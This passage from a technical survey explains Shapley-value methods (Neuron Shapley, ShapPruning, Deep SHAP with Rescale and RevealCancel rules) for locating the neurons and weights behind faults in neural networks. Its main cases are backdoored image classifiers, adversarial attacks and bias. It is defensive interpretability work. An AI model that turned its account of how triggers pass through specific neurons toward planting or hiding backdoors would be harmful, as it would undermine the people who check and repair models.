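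Removing the ten or twenty highest-scoring filters was enough to cripple Inception-v3, and removing thirty brought it down to random guessing.

A fault is usually narrower than a change in overall accuracy, so a closer parallel is Ghorbani and Zou's search for filters that matter for a single class. They scored filters by their contribution to the share of that class's images that the network recognised, after excluding the fifth of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. When they scored filters for carousels, zebras, police vans or dumbbells, removing the top 40 badly damaged recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact. Removing filters by Shapley ranking damaged the chosen class more than ranking them by weight size, response strength or the effect of removing each filter alone. One of the critical dumbbell filters responded to people with visible arms, presumably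 because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them. So the filters responsible for recognising an object need not respond to the object itself. The evidence is thin, with 25 images per class for scoring and 25 for testing.

To reduce unfairness, they scored each of SqueezeNet's 2,976 filters by its contribution to accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race, then removed the filters with the most negative scores. Accuracy on Black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy on the balanced set rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original test faces fell only slightly. They computed the scores on half of the balanced set and measured the results on the other half, so the gain extended to faces not used for scoring.

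The adversarial experiment used images altered so that Inception-v3 assigned them to randomly chosen wrong classes. Removing the 16 filters with the highest values for attack success minus clean accuracy cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. The 0.1% rate applies to images made for the original network. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are gone can make new images that fool the modified network. Against attacks prepared on other architectures, the success rate fell by 37% on average, which better indicates what the repair would achieve in practice.

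Training affects how strongly a behaviour depends on a few neurons. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random filters during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. Removing its highest-scoring filters did less damage than in the first network, though removing thirty still ruined it. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues found a similar effect in small digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons (*Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, 2025). Removing the top 40 neurons reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, while a network trained without the penalty still got about half the digits right. Repairing the same fault by removing neurons should therefore be easier in some networks than in others.

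### Neuron conductance

Ghorbani and Zou compared their scores with neuron conductance, then the leading way to score neurons from gradients. This method gradually changes a baseline input into the actual image, calculates at each step how much of the change in the output passes through a given neuron, and adds up the results. Conductance doesn't require switching neurons off, but it works only if the measure changes smoothly enough to have a useful gradient.

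| | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to random guessing | 30 | about 60 |
| Recognition of carousels after removing 10 and 20 filters | 20%, 8% | 64%, 40% |
| Accuracy on the balanced faces (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7%, after removing 105 filters |
| Filters removed for the same fall in attack success | 16 | 20 |
| Clean accuracy after that removal (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

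Neuron Shapley did better than conductance in every comparison and took a similar amount of time, with conductance taking 19 hours on the same machines. In the adversarial rows, attack success fell just as far with the filters that conductance picked, so the fall alone does not show that Neuron Shapley found the right ones. Its advantage there is a smaller loss of clean accuracy. Part of that advantage may come from the measure, because Neuron Shapley could subtract clean accuracy directly, while conductance needs a gradient and accuracy, as a count of correct answers, has no useful one.

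### Fifty orders instead of thousands

ShapPruning, the backdoor defence, uses far fewer orders. Guan and colleagues also stop measuring within an order when attack success falls below a threshold, for example 0.2, but they discard the remaining neurons' contributions for that order instead of recording zeros.

With few orders, recording zeros adds a lot of noise. Suppose switching off either of two neurons lowers attack success by 0.04 while the backdoor still works and has no effect afterwards. In 50 orders, the first neuron happens to come early enough to have an effect eight times, and the second four times. Recording zeros for the other orders gives the first an average of 0.0064 and the second 0.0032, a difference due entirely to chance. Discarding the zeros gives both an average of 0.04.

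The resulting scores are no longer Shapley values and do not add up to the total attack success, but the difference can help someone repairing the network. If either A or B alone is enough for the backdoor, each scores 1/2. If the backdoor needs both, switching off whichever comes first ends the attack and the other's contribution is discarded, so each scores 1. The scores therefore distinguish the two cases without the one-at-a-time test, which true Shapley values cannot do.

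It also means that neurons late in an order are not measured. Guan and colleagues therefore use an epsilon-greedy rule to move promising neurons forward. After 30 random orders, they build each new order one neuron at a time. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the next neuron comes from the group with the highest scores so far, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it comes from the rest, so that a neuron whose early scores were low by chance can still move up. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 for the next ten orders and 0.3 after that.

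The estimates were checked against a ranking from plain sampling over 5,000 orders, which was taken as the true ranking. After 50 orders, 46 of ShapPruning's top 50 neurons were in the reference top 70, compared with 27 for the bandit method. The test is loose, since a neuron ranked 70th in the reference counts as a success, but the gap between the methods is large.

Guan and colleagues attribute this to the Bernstein bound being conservative, and the formula supports their explanation. With Ghorbani and Zou's settings, every range after 50 samples extends at least 0.14 either side of the estimate. The values of all the neurons add up to about 1, so hardly any neuron can be far enough from the cut-off to drop out. At this stage the bandit method is effectively ordinary truncated sampling, including the zeros. The comparison is therefore good evidence for ShapPruning when a repairer can sample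 only 50 orders, but it doesn't show which method is better with thousands.

### How the cost grows, and what that means for language models

If a network doubles in size, each order has twice as many neurons to switch off and each measurement takes about twice as long, so one order takes about four times as long. The number of orders may also have to rise, because the scores of more neurons add up to the same total, so the differences between them tend to shrink. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many orders.

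The size of a neuron's weights is quicker to compute than its Shapley value, but it is an unreliable substitute. Dixit and colleagues found almost no correlation between weight size and sampled Shapley values in digit classifiers that had about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, and no penalty on large weights.

Researchers who apply the method to language models usually reduce the number of players by scoring components larger than neurons. Many have scored attention heads, which combine information about each word with information from other words in the text. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) adapted truncation and bandit sampling to the 144 heads of XLM-R, a model trained on many languages. They stopped each order once half the heads were off, to give more weight to each head's effect when the model was mostly intact.

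They wanted to remove heads that lower accuracy in a particular language, which is close to fault repair, and switched off only those whose estimated range lay entirely below zero. The model had learned from English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They scored the heads using 512 examples per language and removed between four and nine. Accuracy rose from 84.1% to 85.1% in English and from 73.5% to 77.2% in Chinese. Removing the same number of random heads lowered it to 81.5% and 70.8%. The largest gain was in labelling the parts of speech of Chinese words, where accuracy rose from 50.2% to 62.6% after 18 heads were removed. Random removals raised it to 55.3%, so about five of those twelve points may have depended little on which heads were removed.

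Fekete and Bjerva used the same estimator on two English models, BERT and RoBERTa, to find the heads involved in 67 grammatical constructions. They grouped constructions with similar head scores, then removed the top ten heads for one construction and tested the model on the others. In three of the six BERT groups they compared, accuracy fell significantly more within the group than outside it. This happened in only two of 125 random groupings. In the other three groups, removing the top ten heads did not clearly reduce accuracy more on related constructions than on unrelated ones, which suggests that even a fairly narrow ability can be spread across many heads.

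The largest model in these studies is Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its 32 layers has eight blocks of neurons, called experts, and uses two of them for each word or word fragment. Dixit and colleagues scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities, using 1,000 random orders. This took just under nine days on one A100, a graphics processor built for machine learning. If every order ran to the end, each measurement took about three seconds. At that rate, a single order over a million individual neurons would take 35 days.

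They then tested the arithmetic scores on school mathematics problems, of which the full model solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-scoring expert lowered it by about as much. After the 40 highest-scoring experts were removed, the model solved none of the problems. The ranking from plain sums therefore also applied to word problems. The result is less encouraging for repair, because an expert is a very large unit to remove and the scores don't show which weights inside it matter.

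Interactions between small groups offer another way to cut the cost. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) approximates the Shapley values of heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama using only single heads and pairs:

$$\phi_i \approx \Delta(\{i\}) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i} \Delta(\{i,j\})$$

Here $\Delta(\{i\})$ is what head $i$ achieves alone, and $\Delta(\{i,j\})$ is what the pair achieves beyond the sum of its members' separate results. For the backdoor with a spare, A achieves 1 alone and the pair's term is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, so A gets $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$, the exact Shapley value. In a real network, two heads or neurons working alone achieve nothing, so all the terms would be close to zero if the measure were accuracy or attack success. The 2026 study avoids this by measuring the variety in the heads' attention patterns on 500 mathematics problems, so its scores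 do not measure responsibility for any fault. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) switches off pairs of individual neurons in language models to find groups that work together. The resulting scores are not Shapley values, and they leave out interactions among three or more neurons.

Other recent papers calculate "SHAP values" of attention heads differently. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) calculates each head's contribution to a separate classifier, which is trained to predict from the heads' behaviour whether the language model's answer is right. A high score means that the head is useful for predicting errors, but the head may not cause them. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from scores of this kind but then tests them on the language model itself. The researchers switched off up to 800 heads with high, low or near-zero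 scores, along with equal numbers of random heads, and checked 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect predictions for changes.

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines scores, again not Shapley values, that are meant to find the attention heads behind social bias. In one model, Qwen, these scores had a correlation of −0.95 with scores computed from response length alone, without fairness labels. No set of heads that the researchers switched off reduced unfairness more than random heads from the same layers did.

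## Scoring neurons in one backward pass with Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP avoids the thousands of measurements that sampling needs because it never switches a neuron off. It runs the network on the input being explained and on a baseline, then divides the difference between the two outputs among the neurons, working backwards one layer at a time. The number of passes doesn't depend on how many neurons are scored. But the scores only approximate Shapley values, with errors that depend on how the neurons are connected.

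### Differences instead of gradients

The rules for dividing up the difference come from DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) presented in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. They wanted to fix a weakness of gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to a neuron is how fast the output changes when the neuron's activation changes very slightly. One backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron, but the gradient can be zero for a neuron that matters.

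This happens in the backdoor with a spare, where neuron A or neuron B alone is enough. Let $\text{ReLU}(x)$ be the larger of $x$ and 0, a very common non-linear function in image networks. If the activations $a$ and $b$ are 0 for a clean image and 1 for a triggered one, the output

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

is 1 whenever at least one of the two neurons is on. When both are on, the ReLU receives −1, and a slight change in $a$ or $b$ still leaves it below zero. Both gradients are therefore zero.

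DeepLIFT compares the two images instead. From the clean image to the triggered one, the ReLU's input falls by 2 (from 1 to −1) and its output falls by 1 (from 1 to 0), so each unit of change in the input accounts for half a unit of change in the output. A and B each lower the input by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5, which is its exact Shapley value.

Gradients can also make scores jump. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. A common method scores $x$ by multiplying it by the gradient. This gives 0 when $x$ is just below 10 and about 10 when it is just above, although the neuron's output barely changes. With a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT's score rises smoothly from zero as $x$ passes 10.

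### Multipliers and the chain rule

Write $h_j(x)$ for the activation of neuron $j$ on the input $x$, and $\Delta h_j = h_j(x) - h_j(x^b)$ for its difference from the baseline $x^b$. If $t$ is the output being explained, the contributions $C_j$ of the neurons in a layer have to add up to the difference in that output:

$$\sum_j C_j = \Delta t$$

This is the efficiency property of Shapley values. A neuron's multiplier is its contribution divided by its change from the baseline, $m_{j \to t} = C_j / \Delta h_j$. A multiplier is like a gradient, except that it describes the whole change instead of a tiny one.

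A neuron's weighted sum and its non-linear function each have their own rule. For the sum $s = \sum_i w_i h_i + b$, the multiplier from input $i$ is simply the weight $w_i$. For the non-linear function $f$, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to

$$m_{s \to f(s)} = \frac{f(s) - f(s^b)}{s - s^b}$$

where $s^b$ is the sum on the baseline. If $s$ is very close to $s^b$, the division becomes unstable, and Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary derivative instead. A chain rule then links the layers:

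$$m_{i \to t} = \sum_k m_{i \to k}\, m_{k \to t}$$

The sum runs over the neurons $k$ in the next layer. The whole procedure is:

1. Run the network on the baseline and on the input, and store all the activations.
2. Start at the output and calculate the multipliers of the layer just below it.
3. Use the chain rule to move back one layer at a time.
4. At the layer of interest, multiply each neuron's multiplier by its difference $\Delta h_j$. The result is its score.

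### From DeepLIFT to Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, observed that DeepLIFT's scores are the Shapley values of a linearised network, in which straight lines replace the non-linear functions. In their 2017 paper, they turned this observation into Deep SHAP, which calculates Shapley values for each small component of the network and passes them back as multipliers.

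The change matters for max pooling, a step in many image networks that keeps only the largest of several activations. Suppose the activations are 5, 4 and 0, and all three are 0 on the baseline. The output would still be 4 without the largest activation, so that activation shouldn't get all the credit. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0.

The current version of Deep SHAP averages its scores over many baselines. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) proved in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that this gives the correct Shapley values for the whole set of baselines if the values for each single baseline are correct. The Rescale rule usually doesn't give correct values for a single baseline. Adding baselines makes the average steadier, but it removes the rule's errors only if they cancel.

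### A hidden layer in place of the input

Deep SHAP scores hidden neurons by stopping the backward pass at their layer instead of continuing to the pixels. The layers above form a smaller network whose inputs are the hidden activations. In 2021, Chen and colleagues extended Deep SHAP to chains of separate models and proved that the scores at each stage add up to the full difference in the output.

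In the corresponding Shapley game, each neuron has its activation from the triggered image when it is on and from the baseline when it is off. Turning on only some of the neurons therefore mixes activations from two images, and there may be no real image that would produce that mixture.

The scores account for the whole difference only if everything the output depends on passes through the chosen layer. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer and add them back in later. If a skip connection bypasses the chosen layer, the scores cover only the part of the difference that passes through that layer.

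The last hidden layer is a special case. In most classifiers, the score for class $t$ is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, with no further non-linear step. A neuron's Deep SHAP score is then its outgoing weight times its activation difference:

$$\phi_j = w_{tj}\,\big(h_j(x) - h_j(x^b)\big)$$

This is the exact Shapley value. If a neuron has an outgoing weight of 2 and an activation of 3 on the triggered image and 0.5 on the baseline, its score is $2 \times (3 - 0.5) = 5$. Returning it to its baseline activation lowers the class score by 5 regardless of which other neurons in the layer are on, so the layer has no spares or partners. A repairer can calculate the scores from the weights and activations alone.

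The result applies to the class score but not to the probability calculated from it. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with two neurons whose sum passes through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With both neurons at 0, the output is 0.5. If only the first rises to 50, the output rises to almost 1, and the first neuron is credited with the whole increase of 0.5. If both rise to 100, the output is again almost 1, and each is credited with 0.25. The first neuron's credit halves even though it adds twice as much to the sum, so they recommend explaining the class score instead of the probability.

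Raw class scores have the drawback that a neuron adding 3 points to every class gets credit for a fault it has no part in. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the neuron's average contribution across all classes:

$$C'_{j \to t} = C_{j \to t} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} C_{j \to c}$$

where $n$ is the number of classes. The neuron that adds 3 points everywhere now scores $3 - 3 = 0$.

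### Splitting a sum in proportion

Errors arise in earlier layers, where the scores have to pass back through non-linear functions. Chen, Lundberg and Lee showed in 2019 that the Rescale rule calculates the exact Shapley value of each neuron's weighted sum, treating the sum as a single player. The rule then divides that value among the terms in proportion to their size, but this division can be wrong.

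Take a layer of three neurons whose activations $a$, $b$ and $c$ all go from 0 on the baseline to 1 on the triggered image, and let the output be

$$\text{ReLU}(2a + b - 2) + 0.4c$$

The output rises from 0 to 1.4. The sum inside the ReLU goes from −2 to 1, a change of 3, and the ReLU's output goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/3. The first neuron accounts for 2 of the change of 3 and the second for 1, so their scores are 0.67 and 0.33. The third has a direct linear effect, and its score is 0.4.

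However, the ReLU outputs 0 unless $a$ and $b$ are both on. The sum is exactly 0 with $a$ alone and −1 with $b$ alone. Whichever of the two is turned on later raises the output by 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP with the Rescale rule | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Fall in the output when only this neuron is off | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

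Both sets of scores add up to 1.4, so checking the total would not reveal the error. The Deep SHAP scores violate the symmetry property, because $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable in every subset but score differently. Deep SHAP ranks $a$ and $c$ as the top two, although switching off $b$ alone removes 1.0 of the 1.4.

How much this matters depends on the repair. Removing Deep SHAP's top two neurons, $a$ and $c$, brings the output down to 0, while removing the two with the highest exact values, $a$ and $b$, leaves 0.4. A repairer who deletes the top two is therefore no worse off with Deep SHAP in this case. But if $a$ is also essential for recognising ordinary images, removing $b$ would be the better repair, since it lowers the output as much as removing $a$ does. A repairer who looks only at Deep SHAP's top two would never consider $b$.

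The proportional split is exact when the ReLU's input stays above zero whichever neurons are on. If the sum were $2a + b + 1$, it would go from 1 to 4, and the scores of 2 and 1 would be correct. The errors come from neurons that switch between inactive and active as other neurons are turned on. Backdoors probably involve many of these, because a trigger has to activate neurons that clean images leave inactive.

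### When contributions cancel

A different error appears when one neuron cancels another. Let the output be $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$, with both activations again going from 0 to 1. The input to the ReLU is 0 on both the baseline and the triggered image, so there is no difference to pass back. In the 2021 version of Deep SHAP, Chen and colleagues set the multiplier to 0 in such cases, so both neurons score 0. The exact Shapley values are 0.5 for $a$ and −0.5 for $b$. If $a$ joins first, it raises the output to 1 and $b$ then brings it back to 0. If $b$ joins first, neither has any effect.

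DeepLIFT's alternative, the derivative, does not solve the problem. The slope of a ReLU is 0 below zero and 1 above it. At zero itself, software usually uses a slope of 0, which again gives two scores of 0. With a small positive bias, as in $\text{ReLU}(a - b + 0.1)$, the slope is 1 and the scores become 1 and −1, but the exact values are 0.55 and −0.55.

A missed cancellation can hide a neuron that a fault depends on. The output $a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$ equals the smaller of $a$ and $b$ when neither is negative, so a backdoor built this way needs both neurons. The ReLU term passes no score back, so Deep SHAP gives $a$ a score of 1 and $b$ a score of 0, even though removing $b$ alone would end the attack.

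Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule for this kind of network. It separates the positive terms of the weighted sum from the negative ones and treats them as two players. If $\Delta s^+$ and $\Delta s^-$ are the totals of the two groups, the positive group's share of the change in $f$ is

$$\Delta f^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(s^b + \Delta s^+) - f(s^b)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(s^b + \Delta s^+ + \Delta s^-) - f(s^b + \Delta s^-)\big]$$

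This is the average effect of adding the positive terms first and adding them second. The rule computes the negative group's share in the same way, then divides each group's share proportionally among its terms. For $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$, the positive share is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) = 0.5$ and the negative share is −0.5, and both are exact. In the backdoor that needs the smaller of $a$ and $b$, each neuron now scores 0.5.

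RevealCancel does not improve the scores for the earlier example, $\text{ReLU}(2a + b - 2)$. Both terms are positive, so the rule puts them in the same group and again splits the credit 0.67 to 0.33. Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the two rules as the first members of a family that divides the terms into $k$ groups, with $k = 1$ for Rescale and $k = 2$ for RevealCancel. More groups bring the scores at each neuron closer to their exact values, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with $k$.

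The rules also give different results in trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on simulated DNA sequences that contained one, both or neither of two short patterns, called GATA1 and TAL1 after the proteins that bind to them. One output had to detect sequences with both patterns. In some of these sequences, the Rescale rule gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less for that output, although the correct answer depended on the pattern. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

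Using RevealCancel in every layer made the scores noisier, however, and keeping Rescale in the convolutional layers gave cleaner results on the DNA sequences. On handwritten digits, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made the scores less useful for choosing which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. The better rule therefore depends on the network, and two Deep SHAP programs may rank the same neurons differently if they use different rules.

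### Why exact steps do not give exact scores

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* that the chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values. Computing them correctly for each neuron therefore would not guarantee correct values for the whole network.

Suppose a fault occurs only when three neurons, $a$, $b$ and $c$, are all on, and the network computes this in two steps. It first computes $d = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only if $a$ and $b$ are both on. It then computes $\text{ReLU}(d + c - 1)$, which is 1 only if $d$ and $c$ are both 1. Since the three neurons are equally necessary, each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

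Deep SHAP starts at the output and gives $d$ and $c$ one half each, which is exact for the second step. It then splits $d$'s half equally between $a$ and $b$, which is exact for the first step. The final scores are 1/4 for $a$, 1/4 for $b$ and 1/2 for $c$, so $c$ appears twice as responsible as $a$ or $b$.

A single neuron computing $\text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$ would give the same output whenever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are between 0 and 1, but Deep SHAP would score all three at 1/3. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the network carries out a calculation, even when removing any one neuron would have the same effect in both versions. Such errors can build up over many layers, so scores from a layer near the output should generally be more reliable than those from an early one.

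### How accurate the scores are in practice

The errors in real networks are hard to measure because doing so requires exact Shapley values. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds for these values, notes that exact values take too much computation for most neural networks. Researchers therefore test estimators on very small networks or other simple models, and the results may not hold for larger networks.

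One such test was fairly reassuring. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) studied a small network that predicts corrections for errors in a quantum computer. The network had only 12 input bits, so the researchers could run both the exact calculation and Deep SHAP on 14,000 examples, using 1,000 training samples as baselines for both. Deep SHAP seemed to give more credit to combinations of bits associated with hook errors, in which one fault during a measurement spreads to several parts of the quantum code, but the researchers drew the same conclusions from both sets of scores. They compared the methods using correlations between the bits' scores across all the examples, so the test gives little information about how often Deep SHAP would pick the wrong top few bits for a particular example.

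Other comparisons were less favourable. Ancona and colleagues developed a slower method that estimates the average effect of adding each input to random groups of a given size. They report that it approximates Shapley values significantly better than existing methods across three datasets and network architectures. In a survey of estimation algorithms, Chen and colleagues conclude that DeepLIFT's estimates are more biased than those of this method or of networks designed to make Shapley values easy to calculate. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021), which introduced one such design, compared the methods on networks with random weights, on the grounds that the approximation error does not depend on training. That assumption is doubtful for a backdoor, because training creates the groups of neurons that depend on or cancel one another.

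Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested the rules on a single artificial neuron, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + 100)$, with inputs drawn at random between −1,000 and 1,000. A modified version of RevealCancel came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did and was modestly better than the original RevealCancel. The wide range of inputs makes the neuron cross zero often, which is a difficult case for the Rescale rule.

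Researchers can also test the scores without computing exact values, by checking whether removing high-scoring inputs has the expected effect. In 2021, Chen and colleagues did this for a model that recognises handwritten zeros. Erasing the 10% of pixels with the highest or lowest scores changed the predictions about as much when the scores came from Deep SHAP as when they came from the best sampling method, which used 100,000 samples and took at least ten times as long. Chen and colleagues also cite other researchers' finding that many backward-pass methods, though not DeepLIFT, give scores that do not depend on the network's later layers, which would make those methods useless for locating a fault.

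All these tests scored the inputs to a model. Hidden neurons have fewer layers between them and the output, which should reduce the error, but a layer can contain thousands of them with very similar scores, so even small errors can change the top-K. A repairer can check a few neurons directly by adapting a test from *HarsanyiNet* (2023), which compared Deep SHAP and other estimators with exact values for 12 randomly chosen input variables, holding all other variables at their actual values. Doing the same for 12 hidden neurons around the cut-off would require only 4,096 subsets, and the repairer would have to run only the layers above them for each subset. The repairer should also rerun Deep SHAP with the same other neurons held fixed, so that both sets of scores are for the same game.

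### What a backward pass costs and requires

Deep SHAP needs more computation as the network, the number of inputs or the number of baselines grows. Comparing 100 triggered images with 100 baselines takes 10,000 backward passes, whether the layer has 50 neurons or 5,000. In comparison, evaluating one random order of Inception-v3's filters takes about 220,000 forward passes even with early truncation, and Ghorbani and Zou used thousands of orders. Deep SHAP also gives the same scores every time for the same inputs and baselines, though those scores can still be inaccurate.

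SHARPEN finds suspect neurons with Deep SHAP, which requires a backward pass through the network, from the output down to the layer being scored. The "derivative-free optimization" in SHARPEN's full title refers only to its search for new weights. DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP both need the network's weights and internal activations, so someone who can only send inputs to the network and read its outputs cannot run either.

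They also need a rule for every type of operation between the scored layer and the output. Lundberg and Lee list linear steps, max pooling and functions of a single input as operations for which Shapley values are easy to calculate. The attention heads in language models multiply activations by one another, which is a different kind of operation, so Deep SHAP needs additional rules for them, and those rules have their own approximation errors. Sampling needs no such rules because it only measures the network's output.

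## From scores to layers, neurons and weights

Deep SHAP scores every activation in a layer, and one convolutional layer of a large image network can have more than 100,000 activations. A repairer needs a much shorter list, made up of weights rather than activations, because the network recomputes its activations for each input. SHARPEN first chooses layers, then neurons within those layers, and finally weights within those neurons.

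### Choosing layers, then neurons

For a backdoor, Sun and colleagues start with a triggered image, a set of benign images as the baseline, and the faulty network together with its clean reference model. They also choose the output that the scores explain, which could be the score for the attacker's class. The procedure is:

1. Run Deep SHAP on the triggered image in both networks, for each candidate layer. Every activation $k$ now has two scores, $S_{\text{faulty}}(k)$ and $S_{\text{clean}}(k)$.
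2. Average the absolute differences over the layer's $M$ activations to get the layer's score:

$$C_L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big|S_{\text{faulty}}(k) - S_{\text{clean}}(k)\big|$$

3. Sort the layers by this score and keep the highest.
4. Within each of those layers, rank the activations by their own absolute difference, $C_N(k) = |S_{\text{faulty}}(k) - S_{\text{clean}}(k)|$.
5. Take the top K from each layer and combine the lists.

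Because K applies to each layer separately, four layers and K = 20 produce up to 80 suspects. The procedure took 12 seconds on VGG16, a widely used image network with thirteen convolutional and three fully connected layers. CARE, an earlier repair system that locates faults by causal analysis, took nine and a half hours.

The formulas imply a weakness that Sun and colleagues do not discuss. Because a layer's score is the average of its neurons' scores, the first stage can discard the most suspicious neuron in the network. For example, if one neuron in a layer of 4,096 changes by 40 and the others do not change, the layer scores about 0.01 and ranks below a layer in which every neuron changes by 0.02. The method assumes that a few critical neurons are responsible for the fault, so ranking layers by the sum of their 20 largest differences would fit it better. The first layer would then score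 40 and the second 0.4.

### From an activation to its weights

In a fully connected layer, a suspicious activation belongs to one neuron, so that neuron's incoming weights and bias become suspect. In a convolutional layer, the activation's channel identifies the filter, and its row and column show which patch of the layer's input the filter was covering. Each term in the weighted sum that produced the activation is a weight times an input value, and SHARPEN selects the weights with the largest products as candidates for repair.

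Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case in a VGG16-style network. Layer conv5_3 (the third convolutional layer in the fifth block) has a high score, and the activation of its filter 128 at row 5, column 5 has a difference of 0.85. One of the filter's weights, 0.73, multiplies an input of 1.62 on the triggered image, giving about 1.18. If this product is one of the largest terms in the sum, the weight is a possible cause of the fault.

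Selecting only a few weights within each filter shrinks the search further. Based on the parameter table in *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), each filter in VGG16's fifth block has 4,608 weights and a bias, so searching twenty whole filters would mean adjusting 92,180 numbers.

But the products are not Shapley values, and they can point to the wrong weights. An input's Shapley value in a weighted sum is its weight times its difference from its average over the baseline images, and SHARPEN's product leaves out this average. Here is what that can do, with an invented second weight and invented averages:

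| | Weight | Input on the triggered image | Average input on benign images | Product | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.73 | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Second weight | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first weight has the larger product, but it adds almost the same amount on benign images, so the second weight is the one that passes on the trigger.

With a clean reference model, a repairer can also ask whether the weight itself has changed. A term can differ between the two networks because training on poisoned images altered the weight, or because earlier layers now send it a different input. Let $w$ and $x$ be the weight and input in the faulty network, and $w'$ and $x'$ those in the clean one, both on the triggered image. Then

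$$wx - w'x' = (w - w')\,\frac{x + x'}{2} + (x - x')\,\frac{w + w'}{2}$$

The first part comes from the weight and the second from the input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) proposed the same even split for products of two activations in an early version of DeepLIFT. If the clean network had a weight of 0.70 and an input of 0.10, the term grew by 1.11, and only about 0.03 of that came from the weight. In that case, the backdoor starts in an earlier layer and this weight only passes it on, though changing the weight might still block the backdoor.

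The products also ignore interactions between weights. A ReLU neuron with two products of 2 and a bias of −3 outputs 1. Setting either weight to zero lowers the output to 0, and setting both to zero lowers it no further, although each weight contributes 2 going by the products.

Convolutional layers add another complication because a filter uses the same weights at every position. The maps in VGG16's fifth block are 14 by 14, so each weight enters up to 196 sums, and changing it affects all of them. SHARPEN's illustration ranks the weight by its product in just one of those sums. A better score would add up, over all positions, the product of the weight, its input's difference from the baseline, and Deep SHAP's multiplier from that position's sum to the output.

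Tracing can also go wrong because of the software. When a user names a layer of a network built in PyTorch, a common programming framework, the SHAP package returns scores for that layer's input. Captum, another package, returns scores for its output unless the user asks for the input. In VGG16, the input and output of conv5_1 have the same dimensions, so mistaking one for the other would not produce an error message. The repairer would change filter 42 of conv5_1 when the score belonged to filter 42 of conv4_3, one layer earlier.

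### The layers SHARPEN chose in VGG16

Sun and colleagues demonstrated the method on a VGG16 trained to sort photographs into ten classes. The trigger was a block of 20 by 20 pixels in the bottom right corner of a 224 by 224 image. They selected the last two fully connected layers, which had the highest scores, as well as conv5_1 and conv5_2, which had relatively high scores for convolutional layers.

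They conclude that the backdoor affected the last two layers most. However, those layers would probably have ranked highest anyway, because they are much narrower than the convolutional ones.

A layer's Deep SHAP scores add up to the output's difference from the baseline, as do the conductances in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018). In a sequential network, where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, this is true of every layer. The signed differences between the faulty and clean networks' scores therefore have the same total, $D$, in every layer.

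If all the changes in a layer have the same sign, its score is exactly

$$C_L = \frac{|D|}{M}$$

and the ranking of layers depends only on how many activations they have. Opposing changes push a layer's score above this minimum. For example, changes of +5 and −3 have a total of 2 but an absolute total of 8. So a layer ranks high if it is narrow or if many of its changes cancel out. Neither tells the repairer how much of the fault passes through the layer, because in a sequential network all of it passes through every layer.

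The layers of a standard VGG16 differ greatly in width. The table uses the dimensions given in *Learning in Wilson-Cowan model for metapopulation* (2024) and shows how much more total absolute change a convolutional layer needs to match the score of a fully connected layer with 4,096 neurons.

| Layer | Activations | Change needed to match the fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Late fully connected layer | 4,096 | 1 times |
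| conv5_1 | 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 | 24.5 times |
| conv3_1 | 56 × 56 × 256 = 802,816 | 196 times |
| conv1_1 | 224 × 224 × 64 = 3,211,264 | 784 times |

Wider layers probably have more changes that cancel out, which would partly offset this disadvantage, but it is hard to see how conv1_1 could ever reach the top.

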